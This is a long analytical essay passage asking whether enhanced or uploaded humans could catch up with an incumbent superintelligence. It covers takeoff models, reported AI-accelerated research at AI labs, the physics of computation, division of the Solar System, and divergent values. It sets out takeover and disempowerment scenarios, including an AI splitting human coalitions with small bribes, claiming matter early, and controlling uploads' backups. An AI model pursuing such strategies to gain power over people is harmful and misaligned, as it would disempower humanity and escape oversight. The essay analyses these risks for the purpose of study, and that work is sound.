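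These estimates lie between two camps. Bostrom thought a takeoff could plausibly take days or weeks, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 of an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". Others, such as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, doubt that software could improve more than about tenfold in this way.

In the simple equation, the median values give an exponent of about 1.05, and the combinations in the table range from 0.1 to about 1.43. If Davidson and Houlden are roughly right, a lead in AI software would stay closer to a constant ratio than it does with an exponent of 2, where it explodes. A constant ratio can still be huge. The effective computing power behind AI, which counts better software as if it were more hardware, has recently grown about tenfold a year. If three years of progress at that rate happened in one year, someone who started a year late would be behind by a factor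 of a thousand.

At that pace, eight years would put Ruth behind by 24 powers of ten. But the incumbent would reach the limits of software long before then, since Davidson and Houlden put those limits only 6 to 16 powers of ten away from the starting point. They argue that some such limit must exist, because no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top human expert. They reached their figure by comparing AI training with human learning, then listing ways human learning itself falls short. For example, people live too briefly to make full use of their brains, and most of what they experience has nothing to do with their work. Davidson and Houlden say the resulting distance is massively uncertain.

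In their equations, progress slows well before software reaches its limit, because they assume that returns fall steadily as software approaches it. With the median values, the pace of software progress rises by only about a third after the initial jump. It then falls back to its pre-automation level within about three years, after roughly six years' worth of progress. By one estimate they cite, six years of progress could still turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. But by the time Ruth uploads, the incumbent's software would be improving slowly, and any further growth would have to come mostly from more computers.

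The individual numbers are not very reliable. The simulation leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence discovers an entirely new kind of improvement, which would raise the ceiling, and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation. When automation arrives gradually over five years in the simulation, the odds of three years of progress in one year are similar, but the odds of ten years of progress in one year rise to 32%. The conclusion that software progress eventually slows is more reliable than any estimate of when, because it depends only on there being some limit and on returns falling near it.

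### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

By late 2026 there was direct evidence on the feedback loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

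The figure depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and says the estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its individual workers do.

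The month before, however, Google DeepMind's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's edits, and people still chose the research directions and worked out why training runs went wrong. The company's assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

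The two findings conflict less than they appear to. DeepMind's internal index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, against 0.091 before. DeepMind called this 30% speed-up insignificant because half a year of data could not rule out chance, but a factor of 1.3 is close to the 1.4 that METR obtained with other companies' models included. The most likely reading is that AI had begun to speed up AI research at the leading companies, modestly at DeepMind and more at Anthropic. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the company's faster progress to AI's help in building its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He gave no figure, so his statement adds little to the October numbers except a change of emphasis.

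These speed-ups are already close to the range of 2 to 32 times that Davidson and Houlden gave for full automation. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from software. If AI's contribution at Anthropic worked entirely through software, METR's central estimates imply that software progress was running at about 2.4 times its earlier pace. That would be slightly above the bottom of the range, even though people at Anthropic were still directing the research. With the lower estimate of 1.4, software progress would be running at about 1.6 times its earlier pace. Either the eventual speed-up will be well above their minimum, or the easy gains are coming early and full automation will add less than they expected.

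If each point on such an index represents the same proportional gain in capability, a faster climb means that the growth rate itself has risen, as it does when the exponent is above 1. But one year at one company cannot show that this will continue. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

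DeepMind did catch up after falling behind. In August 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis no longer considered it a leading laboratory. By the end of November, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, DeepMind's new models had brought it back to the front, while Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace. Kavukcuoglu attributed much of DeepMind's improvement to investments made six or seven months earlier. DeepMind had some of the world's largest data centres and thousands of people who understood the same technology as its competitors, so its recovery is better evidence about well-equipped followers than about someone in Ruth's position.

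### Followers who can copy

The simple model assumes that the follower repeats all the leader's work, but real followers copy some of it. The fullest discussion of how much copying helps is about countries. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could reach a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone.

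Today a richer country can't simply buy more workers, so economies have grown at a roughly constant rate and their relative sizes haven't changed much. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and growth accelerates. Davidson models this with the same equation as the exponent-2 case above. A larger country then grows faster than a smaller one, so its relative lead increases. If one economy starts out twice as large as another, it is 11 times as large by the time the larger one has grown tenfold.

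Trade is the first obstacle to this. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so if the United States stopped trading while it had its present quarter of world output, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world this way. Davidson thinks that is possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise could bring the United States to about 70%. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt at first. But if output can double every year or even every week, a country might accept a short slump in return for lasting dominance.

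Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that technology spreads. Followers can buy, copy or steal discoveries that the leader had to make, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a single published graph of performance against thinking time made similar systems much easier to build. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad. Davidson imagines superintelligent American systems instructing workers in German factories to build new robots, which would then be in Germany. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

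*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND, examines when early leads last and when they fade. It models a leading and a following economic bloc and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions produced two patterns. In one, copying and slow investment erode the lead. In the other, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows until no realistic policy would let the follower close the gap.

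An intelligence explosion is enough to cause the second pattern in Sytsma's model, but a lead can also become permanent without one. If using AI widely produces the experience that improves it, the bloc that uses it most will improve it fastest. The profits can pay for more hardware, which allows wider use. This matters for Ruth because an incumbent that does most of the world's work could keep extending its lead even if thinking about its own design no longer helped much. Sytsma also found that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. Acting can still narrow a lead that comes from accumulated experience and investment, but it mostly doesn't narrow a large lead that comes from AI improving itself.

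The arithmetic of growth applies equally to countries and minds, and so does the advantage of copying over discovering. But the reasons to expect copying are mostly about countries. American technology would spread because rival American companies want to sell it, and a single mind has no rival companies inside it. Davidson thinks that even a company would leak less than a country, because it is better coordinated. An incumbent superintelligence could be better coordinated still. As a small example of a leader guarding its methods, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of the report, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster.

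The condition about half of world output also seems to apply differently to Ruth. Countries shut out by the leader can trade with each other because most of the world's economy lies outside any one country. If the incumbent does most of the world's thinking when Ruth starts, a bloc of enhanced humans who share their discoveries would start out doing less thinking than the incumbent. Belonging to such a bloc would help Ruth, but it wouldn't give her the majority that Davidson's argument requires.

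Copying might also work less well for minds than for factories. A South Korean company could install a Japanese machine and use it the same week. Ruth's mind is organized like a human brain, so a learning method designed for a very different mind might not work in hers unless she first became more like the incumbent. But an incumbent that wanted to help could send her a finished design in seconds, whereas countries took decades to build what they needed to catch up. Diffusion would therefore be weaker than between countries if the incumbent kept its methods to itself, and much stronger if it shared them. Sytsma's model also assumes that AI remains a reliable tool of the leading bloc, so it does not cover cases where the AI itself is the leader.

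### Three orders of events

**A fast takeoff happens before anyone is enhanced.** Suppose AI goes from human level to superintelligence in three months, and Ruth becomes the first person to upload some years later. Nobody could keep up during those three months, since no form of enhancement works that fast. When Ruth starts, the AI's lead is at or near its maximum. If the AI is close to the limit of its abilities, she can in principle repeat its progress. This might take her three months with the same resources, or two and a half years at a tenth of the AI's pace. But the AI would be watching and could stop her at almost any point.

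**A slow takeoff gives people time to enhance along the way.** Over twenty or thirty years, people could use each generation of AI to improve themselves, and each advance would have time to spread, so their late start would matter little. They would probably still fall behind, because a living brain improves more slowly than software, and in the simple model a slower pace is a bigger disadvantage than a late start. With an exponent of 0.5, a mind that grows at half the leader's pace never falls behind by more than a factor of four, but with an exponent of 1 it keeps falling further behind until the leader reaches a ceiling.

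People could stay close if uploading became possible partway through the takeoff, since they could then improve at something like the speed of AI. Present research gives little reason to expect that, because emulation is still a long way off and AI is already accelerating. A slow takeoff might help Ruth more by making it more likely that several AI powers exist. If one withheld its discoveries, she might get them from another.

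**Enhancement begins after the incumbent has reached the ceiling.** In this case, the gap is the same whether Ruth starts after eight years or eighty, and it begins to close as soon as she begins to grow. She may improve faster than the incumbent did, because she can observe which designs worked. Under Davidson and Houlden's median values, the software explosion slows to a fraction of its peak speed well before the eighth year, which puts Ruth closest to this case. If their limits are much too low, or if a superintelligence finds ways to improve that they didn't model, the incumbent will still be improving while she tries to catch up.

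For an enhanced human who wants to match the incumbent's intelligence, a late start is much less of an obstacle than a slow mind or a lower ceiling. But the incumbent could have spent its years at the ceiling collecting computers, energy and allies, and Ruth would not acquire those just by becoming as intelligent as it is.

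## Would equal intelligence bring equal power?

Even if Ruth catches up completely, so that her mind has the same design as the incumbent's, she could still be far weaker. A design has to run on a computer, and a computer needs matter to build, energy to run and some way to get rid of heat.

### What a mind runs on

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out the most that any computer could do. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with a given energy to change from one distinct state to another, which leads to a simple limit:

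operations per second ≤ 2E / πħ

Here E is the computer's energy and ħ is a constant of nature. A one-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, though Lloyd warns that nobody may ever get near this figure. The limit rises in proportion to energy, and Ruth cannot raise it by rearranging the computer's parts. If she divides the same energy among a thousand times as many components, each one runs at a thousandth of the speed.

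Heat sets a much tighter limit in practice. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) puts the energy of a switch in a modern computer at about 10^-17 joules, so better engineering could cut this energy by a factor of about 3,500. After that, an ordinary computer at room temperature can do more only if it gets more power. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could escape this limit, but it is uncertain when anyone will build useful ones.

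In space, a computer can lose heat only by radiating it. Halving the computer's temperature halves the energy needed to erase each bit, but a radiator at half the temperature gives off only a sixteenth as much heat per square metre, so it has to be much larger. Cold computers can therefore do more computation per joule but less per kilogram than hot, compact ones. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for hypothetical minds powered by stars or black holes.

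Distance matters too, because no signal travels faster than light. Curtis and colleagues estimate delays of about ten minutes in a mind spread around a star like the Sun. They suggest that delay may matter more than total power in determining whether such a system is one mind or a loose federation. Gathering the mass in one place would shorten the delays but make it harder to shed heat. Light crosses a ball the size of Jupiter in half a second, yet at room temperature the ball's surface could radiate less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. An incumbent that wanted to use much of the Sun's power would have to spread out, and it would probably process information quickly within each part but slowly as a whole.

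A small mind therefore has one advantage over a large one, because it can apply its full capacity to a problem sooner. The advantage is limited, because the part of the incumbent nearest to Ruth could still be much larger than her entire mind.

### Good treatment with very little matter

An incumbent could treat Ruth well while leaving her with few resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that this is a likely future for humanity if AI development stays on its present course. A superintelligence could share knowledge and technology while giving up almost nothing, but it couldn't use any matter it gave to people. An AI that cared about people even slightly would therefore look after them very well, but with a tiny share of its resources. The essay compares this to how humans would probably feel about a civilization of intelligent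 octopuses, which they wouldn't want to die out if they could save it safely and with little effort. A mature superintelligence would also have no reason to exploit people as farmers exploit animals, since people would produce nothing it needed.

But only so much computation fits into a given amount of matter, so people with a tiny allowance could never reach the level of the strongest AIs, however long they lived. In a comment, the essay's author gave rough odds of 2% that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, 20% that it dies out and 1% that its future is warped against its wishes. That leaves about 77% for comfortable disempowerment. The author also thought that the AIs might deny people direct access to the physical world to keep them harmless. Ruth would then have computing time but no way to build anything outside her computer.

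One reader objected that this outcome depends on a very fragile balance, since humanity would die out if the AIs valued people slightly less, and the AIs would share real power if they valued people slightly more. The range of concern for people that would produce this outcome seems wider than that. The essay's estimate of about 4 billion reachable galaxies, at 100 billion stars each, gives 4 × 10^20 stars. An AI could give humanity anything from one star to a billion galaxies without handing over most of the reachable universe.

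Another reader cited Yudkowsky's comparison with billionaires. If an AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, leaving enough light for Earth would take about the same share of its resources as a couple of dollars takes of a billionaire's wealth, and billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. The author replied that billionaires face more worthy causes than they can afford, whereas humanity as a whole is a single conspicuous cause that would take few resources to support. This is a fair answer, but it works only if the AI cares about people at all, and the author accepts that the whole argument depends on this.

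A third reader asked why intelligent beings should always want more, when so many human traditions praise moderation. Someone answered that greedy minds would outgrow moderate ones unless the moderate ones worked together to restrain them. The reader's objection matters a great deal for Ruth, because a single dominant incumbent has no rivals to outgrow it. If it wanted little, it could leave most of the Solar System to whoever asked.

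### Equal shares

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined a more generous division. A friendly superintelligence would become the "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the Solar System, which would let people do as they liked but refuse any command that harmed someone else. Everyone then alive could stay on Earth or upload and receive "a six-billionth share of the Solar System" (the world population was about six billion). This was Yudkowsky's guess about what a friendly AI would choose, and he did not want programmers to build it in.

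Equal shares run into trouble once people can copy themselves. If the Sysop redivided everything whenever a new person appeared, the fastest copiers would take everyone else's matter, and humanity could clone itself into poverty within seconds. Yudkowsky's solution has two parts:

1. The Sysop divides the mass once, among the people who exist at that moment, and keeps track of ownership afterwards. Ruth's copies can then draw only on Ruth's share.
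2. Anyone who creates a new person must give that person a Minimum Living Space.

Yudkowsky's mailing-list post *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) defines this minimum as enough matter to run as a superintelligence at full speed, without running out of storage, until the universe ends or new resources become available. He guessed that the Solar System contained billions of times this minimum, perhaps quadrillions, for each living person. Creating someone with an urge to reproduce might require a thousand times the minimum, so that the new person would have enough matter to act on that urge.

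Without a minimum, even a huge share shrinks quickly when it is divided among copies. If Ruth starts with 1.6 × 10^17 kilograms, and she and all her copies divide in two every hour, each has about one kilogram after 57 hours.

*Splitting the Sun Equally*, a 2026 post on the same forum, applies the idea to sunlight. Each person owns one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, and anyone whose solar panels collect more than that must rent the extra from other people. The post mentions a loophole in which a person could run a million copies of herself, use the new slices of sunlight that the law creates for them, and then archive all the copies but one. Yudkowsky's one-time division would close this loophole. It would also stop Ruth from gaining power by copying herself, because all her copies would have to split her original share of matter.

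### One person against half the planets

The planets have a combined mass of about 2.7 × 10^27 kilograms. If the incumbent keeps half of this and today's 8.2 billion people split the rest equally, each person gets about 1.6 × 10^17 kilograms, the mass of a rocky asteroid 47 kilometres across. Most of each share would be hydrogen and helium, because Jupiter and Saturn hold more than nine-tenths of the planets' mass. If they divide the Sun's output the same way, each person also gets over a thousand times as much power as all of humanity uses now. That should be plenty for each of them to become superintelligent, but the incumbent would still have 8.2 billion times as much mass and power as any one of them.

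Ruth's position changes a great deal if people pool their shares. The table shows how heavily the incumbent outweighs groups of different sizes.

| People who pool their shares | If the incumbent keeps half | If the incumbent keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 billion to 1 | 74 billion to 1 |
| 1 million | 8,200 to 1 | 74,000 to 1 |
| 1 billion | 8.2 to 1 | 74 to 1 |
| Everyone | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

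The 90% figure comes from an old argument about the Sysop. Eugen Leitl, another member of the mailing list, estimated that supervising everyone would take at least 90% of all resources. Yudkowsky accepted the figure for the sake of argument in his reply, *Re: Post Singularity Earth* (2002), but said it would hardly matter. He thought that sharing 10^51 bytes of computer memory instead of 10^52 would feel to citizens more like a 2% overhead. He may be right about how pleasant their lives would be, but the same overhead gives the incumbent nine times the resources of a coalition that would otherwise match it.

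A coalition can be a rival without matching the incumbent, since it only has to change what the incumbent can achieve. Takahashi points out that the difficulty of many problems grows exponentially with their size, so extra computing power generally brings only logarithmic gains. For example, if a mind plans a series of moves by checking every possibility, and each step has ten options, it needs ten times the computing power to look one step further ahead. The incumbent would see about ten steps further than Ruth alone, but only one step further than a coalition of 820 million people. Takahashi concludes that an agent needs orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else to be sure of staying ahead. This reasoning is about outthinking an opponent. In a contest of force, greater mass might give a more direct advantage.

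If people receive roughly equal shares, then, a rival is much more likely to be a coalition than one person. The coalition would have to hold together while the incumbent tried to break it up, and the incumbent could do this by giving away little of its matter. Suppose all of humanity has pooled its half, and the incumbent offers to increase the share of anyone who leaves by a tenth. If half the members accept, the incumbent gives away 5% of its mass and still has almost twice as much as the remaining coalition. Each member might take the offer, reasoning that the coalition would survive one departure.

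Distance also makes cooperation harder. Members scattered around the Sun would wait minutes for one another's messages, and Takahashi notes that no network of separate computers can guarantee a quick joint decision when some of its links or members may fail. The incumbent's parts would face the same delays, but they would at least have the same goals.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) discuss how countries could cooperate to tax capital when its owners can easily move it elsewhere. They place a "tenuous hope" in AI, which could monitor everyone well enough to catch defectors quickly and could commit itself to punishing them even when doing so was no longer in its interest. A coalition of uploads could try to hold itself together with the same kind of monitoring and commitment, and its members might even let one another inspect their minds. They could also hand all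 their matter to a single mind that they trusted. That would solve the problem of defection, but they would depend on that mind's goodwill much as they had depended on the incumbent's.

### Could the shares change over time?

These shares have value only if the incumbent respects them. In the discussion under *on owning galaxies*, one commenter thought property might well survive, because AIs trained to follow the law and their makers' published rules could let existing institutions continue. Another asked why a superintelligence would give the universe to people who might later replace it with a different AI. If the incumbent reasons that way, Ruth can't rely on having anything to trade or save.

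If property does last, trade would make Ruth richer but probably wouldn't improve her relative position. Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries have been able to catch up because better equipment could make their workers far more productive. Once machines do all the work, this advantage disappears, and countries' relative incomes stay roughly proportional to their starting capital. Ruth would have the same problem, because an equally intelligent incumbent doesn't need her labour. Large investors also tend to earn higher returns, partly because some investments have fixed costs. People with small shares would therefore have a financial reason to pool them, even if they didn't want to challenge the incumbent.

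Saving is a more promising route to power. In Patel's 2026 interview with Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, Trammell compared someone who eventually has enough capital with someone who never has enough because they want to turn their head into a "galaxy brain". The second person saves more and in the long run owns most of the wealth. Imas objected that people's wants usually run out, and that the great industrialists of the past ended up building libraries. Patel replied that they built libraries because they were going to die.

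An upload might live indefinitely, so Ruth could have a long time to catch up. If her wealth grew one percentage point a year faster than the incumbent's, she would catch up in about 2,300 years. But the incumbent needn't die either, and it may be at least as patient as she is. The number of planets is also fixed, so she can gain matter only when someone sells it. If the incumbent never sells, she can buy at most the half that everyone else owns.

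Trammell and Patel advise people who want a large share of the future, but aren't already among the richest, to take unusually big risks, though they add that this will probably ruin them. In the extreme case, all 8.2 billion people would stake their shares on one lottery draw. The winner alone would match the incumbent, and everyone else would have nothing.

Some matter outside the Solar System may still be unowned, and settling it could change the shares far more than saving could. But the incumbent has good reason to claim it early because, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the expansion of the universe puts another galaxy permanently out of reach every few years. An incumbent with an eight-year lead could have sent probes in every direction before Ruth woke up. Her best hope is that it chose not to, or that it accepted rules like those in *Splitting the Sun Equally*,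 which leave other stars open to whoever reaches them.

Settlers might prefer to live far from stars. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* points out that computers use energy most efficiently in these cold regions. Space there is about three degrees above absolute zero, and erasing a bit takes about a hundredth of the energy it takes at room temperature. But there is also very little energy to collect, so settlers would have to bring their own.

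Ruth would gain less power from matter around other stars than its mass suggests. A signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest of them, so she couldn't use a computer there as part of one quick mind. She would have to send a copy of herself and let it make its own decisions. After a few thousand years apart, the copy might no longer want what she wants.

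## Would superintelligent humans have conflicting goals?

Even a copy of Ruth may develop different aims from hers, and the incumbent began as a different kind of mind, so its aims will almost certainly differ from hers. Different aims don't have to conflict, though. If Ruth wants to compose operas and the incumbent wants to prove theorems, each can use its own computers. They conflict only if one wants something that the other's success would prevent, such as most of the matter in the Solar System or a universe without suffering.

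Most enhanced people could probably coexist with an existing superintelligence that was reasonably humane. A minority probably could not, and nobody has good evidence about how large that minority would be.

### Why people who agree now might come apart

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a superintelligence lacking just one of them could pursue all the others and still produce a worthless future. For example, a mind that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning about AI. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the warning should not apply to people too. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with pleasant illusions inside a machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future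 built on either wish would be nearly worthless.

The worry depends on how well people's preferences still agree when one of them searches very hard for the best outcome. Suppose Ruth and Omar each score a large number of possible futures. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If Ruth picks her favourite from a thousand futures, it will on average be 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one by her scoring and 2.9 by his. With a million futures to choose from, the figures are 4.9 and 4.4. Omar would rather have chosen for himself, but he still gains from her search, and he gains more when she considers more futures.

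For her choice to be bad for him, the correlation has to break down among the strange futures that only a superintelligence could find. If it is zero there, her favourite is no better for him than a future picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter contain nothing that anyone values. Researchers call this "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Carlsmith says the argument is not conclusive and its supporters need to explain much better when and why the correlation would fail.

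His best example of such a failure is a pair of moral theories. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, while strict negative utilitarians care only about minimizing suffering. In ordinary life they support many of the same causes, and Carlsmith notes that they think alike and belong to the same blogging communities. But a classical utilitarian would consider a galaxy with a trillion blissful lives and one bad headache close to perfect, and a strict negative utilitarian would prefer an empty galaxy. If they could rearrange galaxies, the classical utilitarian would fill them with bliss, while the negative utilitarian would want nothing in them that could suffer.

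Real people do disagree this deeply. In a discussion of *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of Yudkowsky's plan for a friendly superintelligence, someone wrote that the plan might do net harm if it made a universe full of paperclips less likely. (An AI that turns everything into paperclips is the standard example of a worthless future.)

Thinking harder might not make superintelligent humans' goals converge. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs, since a bridge built on bad physics falls down, but nothing similar corrects a mind's goals. An AI that made its partly inconsistent goals consistent could therefore end up with any of a great many different sets of goals. Human goals are partly inconsistent too, and Carlsmith asks "what part of that doesn't apply to humans?" People's goals start closer to one another's than to an AI's, but nobody has shown how close they must start to end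 up compatible. Selfishness makes conflict more likely, because even two perfect egoists with identical psychology would each want the resources for himself.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that nobody should trust anyone else with great power, or even trust their own future self, since a book or a love affair might change them. Carlsmith takes the argument this far to test it, but does not accept the conclusion. He thinks that many of its premises are doubtful and that a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips. In his view, much of the danger in these scenarios comes from assuming that a single agent has unlimited power, whatever its values.

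One commenter on his essay objected that ordinary population growth also adds people who don't share one's values, yet hardly anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This is a good reply to the idea that difference is harmful in itself, but it applies less well to Ruth and the incumbent. More people make everyone richer because they do useful work, and an incumbent as intelligent as Ruth doesn't need her work.

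### Would enhanced humans be easier to trust than an AI?

An enhanced human could be harder to align than an AI in several ways, even though Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned". She would start with drives for status, pleasure, power and survival, which regularly lead ordinary people to act against their own moral beliefs. Clever people can also keep up a deception for years.

An AI company can pause its model, read some of its reasoning, test it in a simulated world and return to an earlier version if something looks wrong, but nobody can do any of this with a living brain. The parents of a genetically enhanced child would wait about twenty years to learn how her character had turned out. Even if it turned out well, that would be weak evidence about the next child, who would have different genes and a different upbringing. Scientists also couldn't reliably predict the character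 of people far cleverer than anyone alive, because they would have no data on such people.

Uploading removes some of these difficulties.

| Difficulty with a living brain | What uploading changes |
|---|---|
| Selfish drives | A faithful copy keeps them, though the upload could edit them |
| Corruption by power | Nothing, and an upload might gain power faster |
| Nobody can read the person's thoughts | Every state of the software is on record, but someone has to understand it |
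| Nobody can pause the person or restore an earlier version | Both become easy for whoever controls the computer |
| Every person is different | One trusted person can be copied, but the copies drift apart |

These tools make Ruth safer only if someone is willing and able to use them. If the incumbent holds her backups and can pause her at will, it can correct her, but she is hardly an independent power. If she controls her own computer, she decides which version of herself runs, and if she turned cruel, she could delete her gentler backups. Restoring an old version would also erase whatever she had experienced since, which is a serious thing to do to a person. Editing is also dangerous because someone who finds guilt inconvenient could remove it.

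Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. People fall far short of those standards, and he found the AI models of the time nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish. He adds that training AI to do economically useful work could make it less nice.

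A commenter on *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* who shared this optimism pointed out that AI values are also much more uncertain. AI could be better than people on average and still be far worse in the bad cases. In Ruth's world, people have survived eight years with the incumbent, which rules out some of those cases, so a conflict there could begin because of Ruth's faults rather than the incumbent's.

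### Does power change people?

There is little evidence on how great power affects people who no longer have to fight for it. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) looked at hereditary rulers who had lived under fairly little pressure. About half seemed to have ruled well. The rest had fallen under the influence of nobles and neglected everyone else.

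The commenter did not list the rulers, say how many there were or explain what counted as ruling well. Another reader suspected that the story of a good king misled by bad advisers is partly an excuse, since it is safe for subjects to believe. So this survey should not change anyone's opinion much.

Even a careful history of rulers would have trouble separating the effects of character from the effects of power, because some positions attract ruthless people and some require ruthless acts from whoever holds them. A laboratory experiment can separate these effects by giving power to people chosen at random, but that power is usually limited to something like dividing a small sum of money for an hour. The rulers and experimental subjects also all had ordinary human brains and depended on other people. Ruth could live for thousands of years, copy herself and rewrite her own motives, which no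 one in history has come close to doing.

### Shared human nature

The opposing case begins with biology. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that all human minds must share one basic design. A complex ability needs many genes working together. If it needs six, each carried by a tenth of the population, only one person in a million has all six, so natural selection can do little to favour it. Complex abilities can therefore evolve only in small steps, each of which spreads to nearly everyone before the next one builds on it. That is why all known cultures have joy, anger and disgust, and why Yudkowsky thought Einstein's brain must have had very nearly the same design as a village idiot's. His one exception was differences between the sexes.

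The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made a similar case in 1990. Their paper *On Universality and Uniqueness* attributes both the design all humans share and the tens of thousands of small genetic differences between people to the same evolutionary process.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that humans are alike only by comparison with all possible minds. By human standards they vary enormously, and two people can't settle an argument by appealing to what everyone has in common. A negative utilitarian, for example, has the same emotions as everyone else but still prefers an empty galaxy.

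A more serious problem is that the argument depends on slow evolution. When someone else in the discussion raised ideas and inventions, the reply was that the rule doesn't hold for them, because designers can make many coordinated changes at once. Ruth's edits to her own mind are inventions too. Shared biology is a reason to expect her to resemble other people on the day she uploads, but that reason weakens with every edit.

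Unity among humans makes peace more likely only if the incumbent superintelligence has human values. If its goals are alien to people and it merely tolerates them, humans with more in common could more easily agree on what to take from it.

### Would wiser people agree?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a friendly superintelligence should work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and then act where those wishes agree. The plan therefore relies on some agreement among people, but not complete agreement. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated wish is for box B. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred but also wishes to become someone who hates nobody, his extrapolated wish is to leave Steve alone.

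Yudkowsky named three things that can make such wishes hard to act on: spread (the wish depends on chance or can't be predicted), muddle (the person would be unhappy either way) and distance (her present self could hardly understand the wish). He imagined an 80% chance that people's far-future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That would be a decent reason not to destroy any cheesecake today, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

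He worried that perhaps only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice on reflection. The other 80% might then approve a rule letting anyone with a computer do anything with it, including creating and torturing conscious beings, since they would lose nothing by it.

Even an incumbent that followed Yudkowsky's plan perfectly could face organized opposition from decent people. It would not share Ruth's goals, because it would count her wishes as one person's among billions. Yudkowsky accepted that he might himself belong to a 5% minority of thoroughgoing libertarians whom the majority would overrule, and he felt no duty to change his mind if that happened. Five per cent of 8.2 billion people is 410 million. If the incumbent kept half the planets and divided the rest equally, and this minority pooled its shares, the incumbent would have only 20 times as many planets as the minority.

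Oliver Habryka is more hopeful about individuals. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), he argues that even most dictators would want a world full of flourishing people if they were secure, well informed and able to make themselves wiser. ("CEV" is short for coherent extrapolated volition.) Dictators have friends and a sense of beauty, and they do much of their wrongdoing to stay in power. A vengeful one might torture a particular enemy forever, which would be terrible, but only someone with a much stranger mind would create trillions of copies of that enemy to torture. Habryka is more than 90% confident about Putin.

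Several readers disagreed. One thought that many people enjoy cruelty for its own sake and might still endorse it after reflection. Habryka himself accepts that humans may diverge radically as they change themselves. His conclusion also matters less for rivalry than for the value of the future, because two people who each want a flourishing world can still fight over what kind to build.

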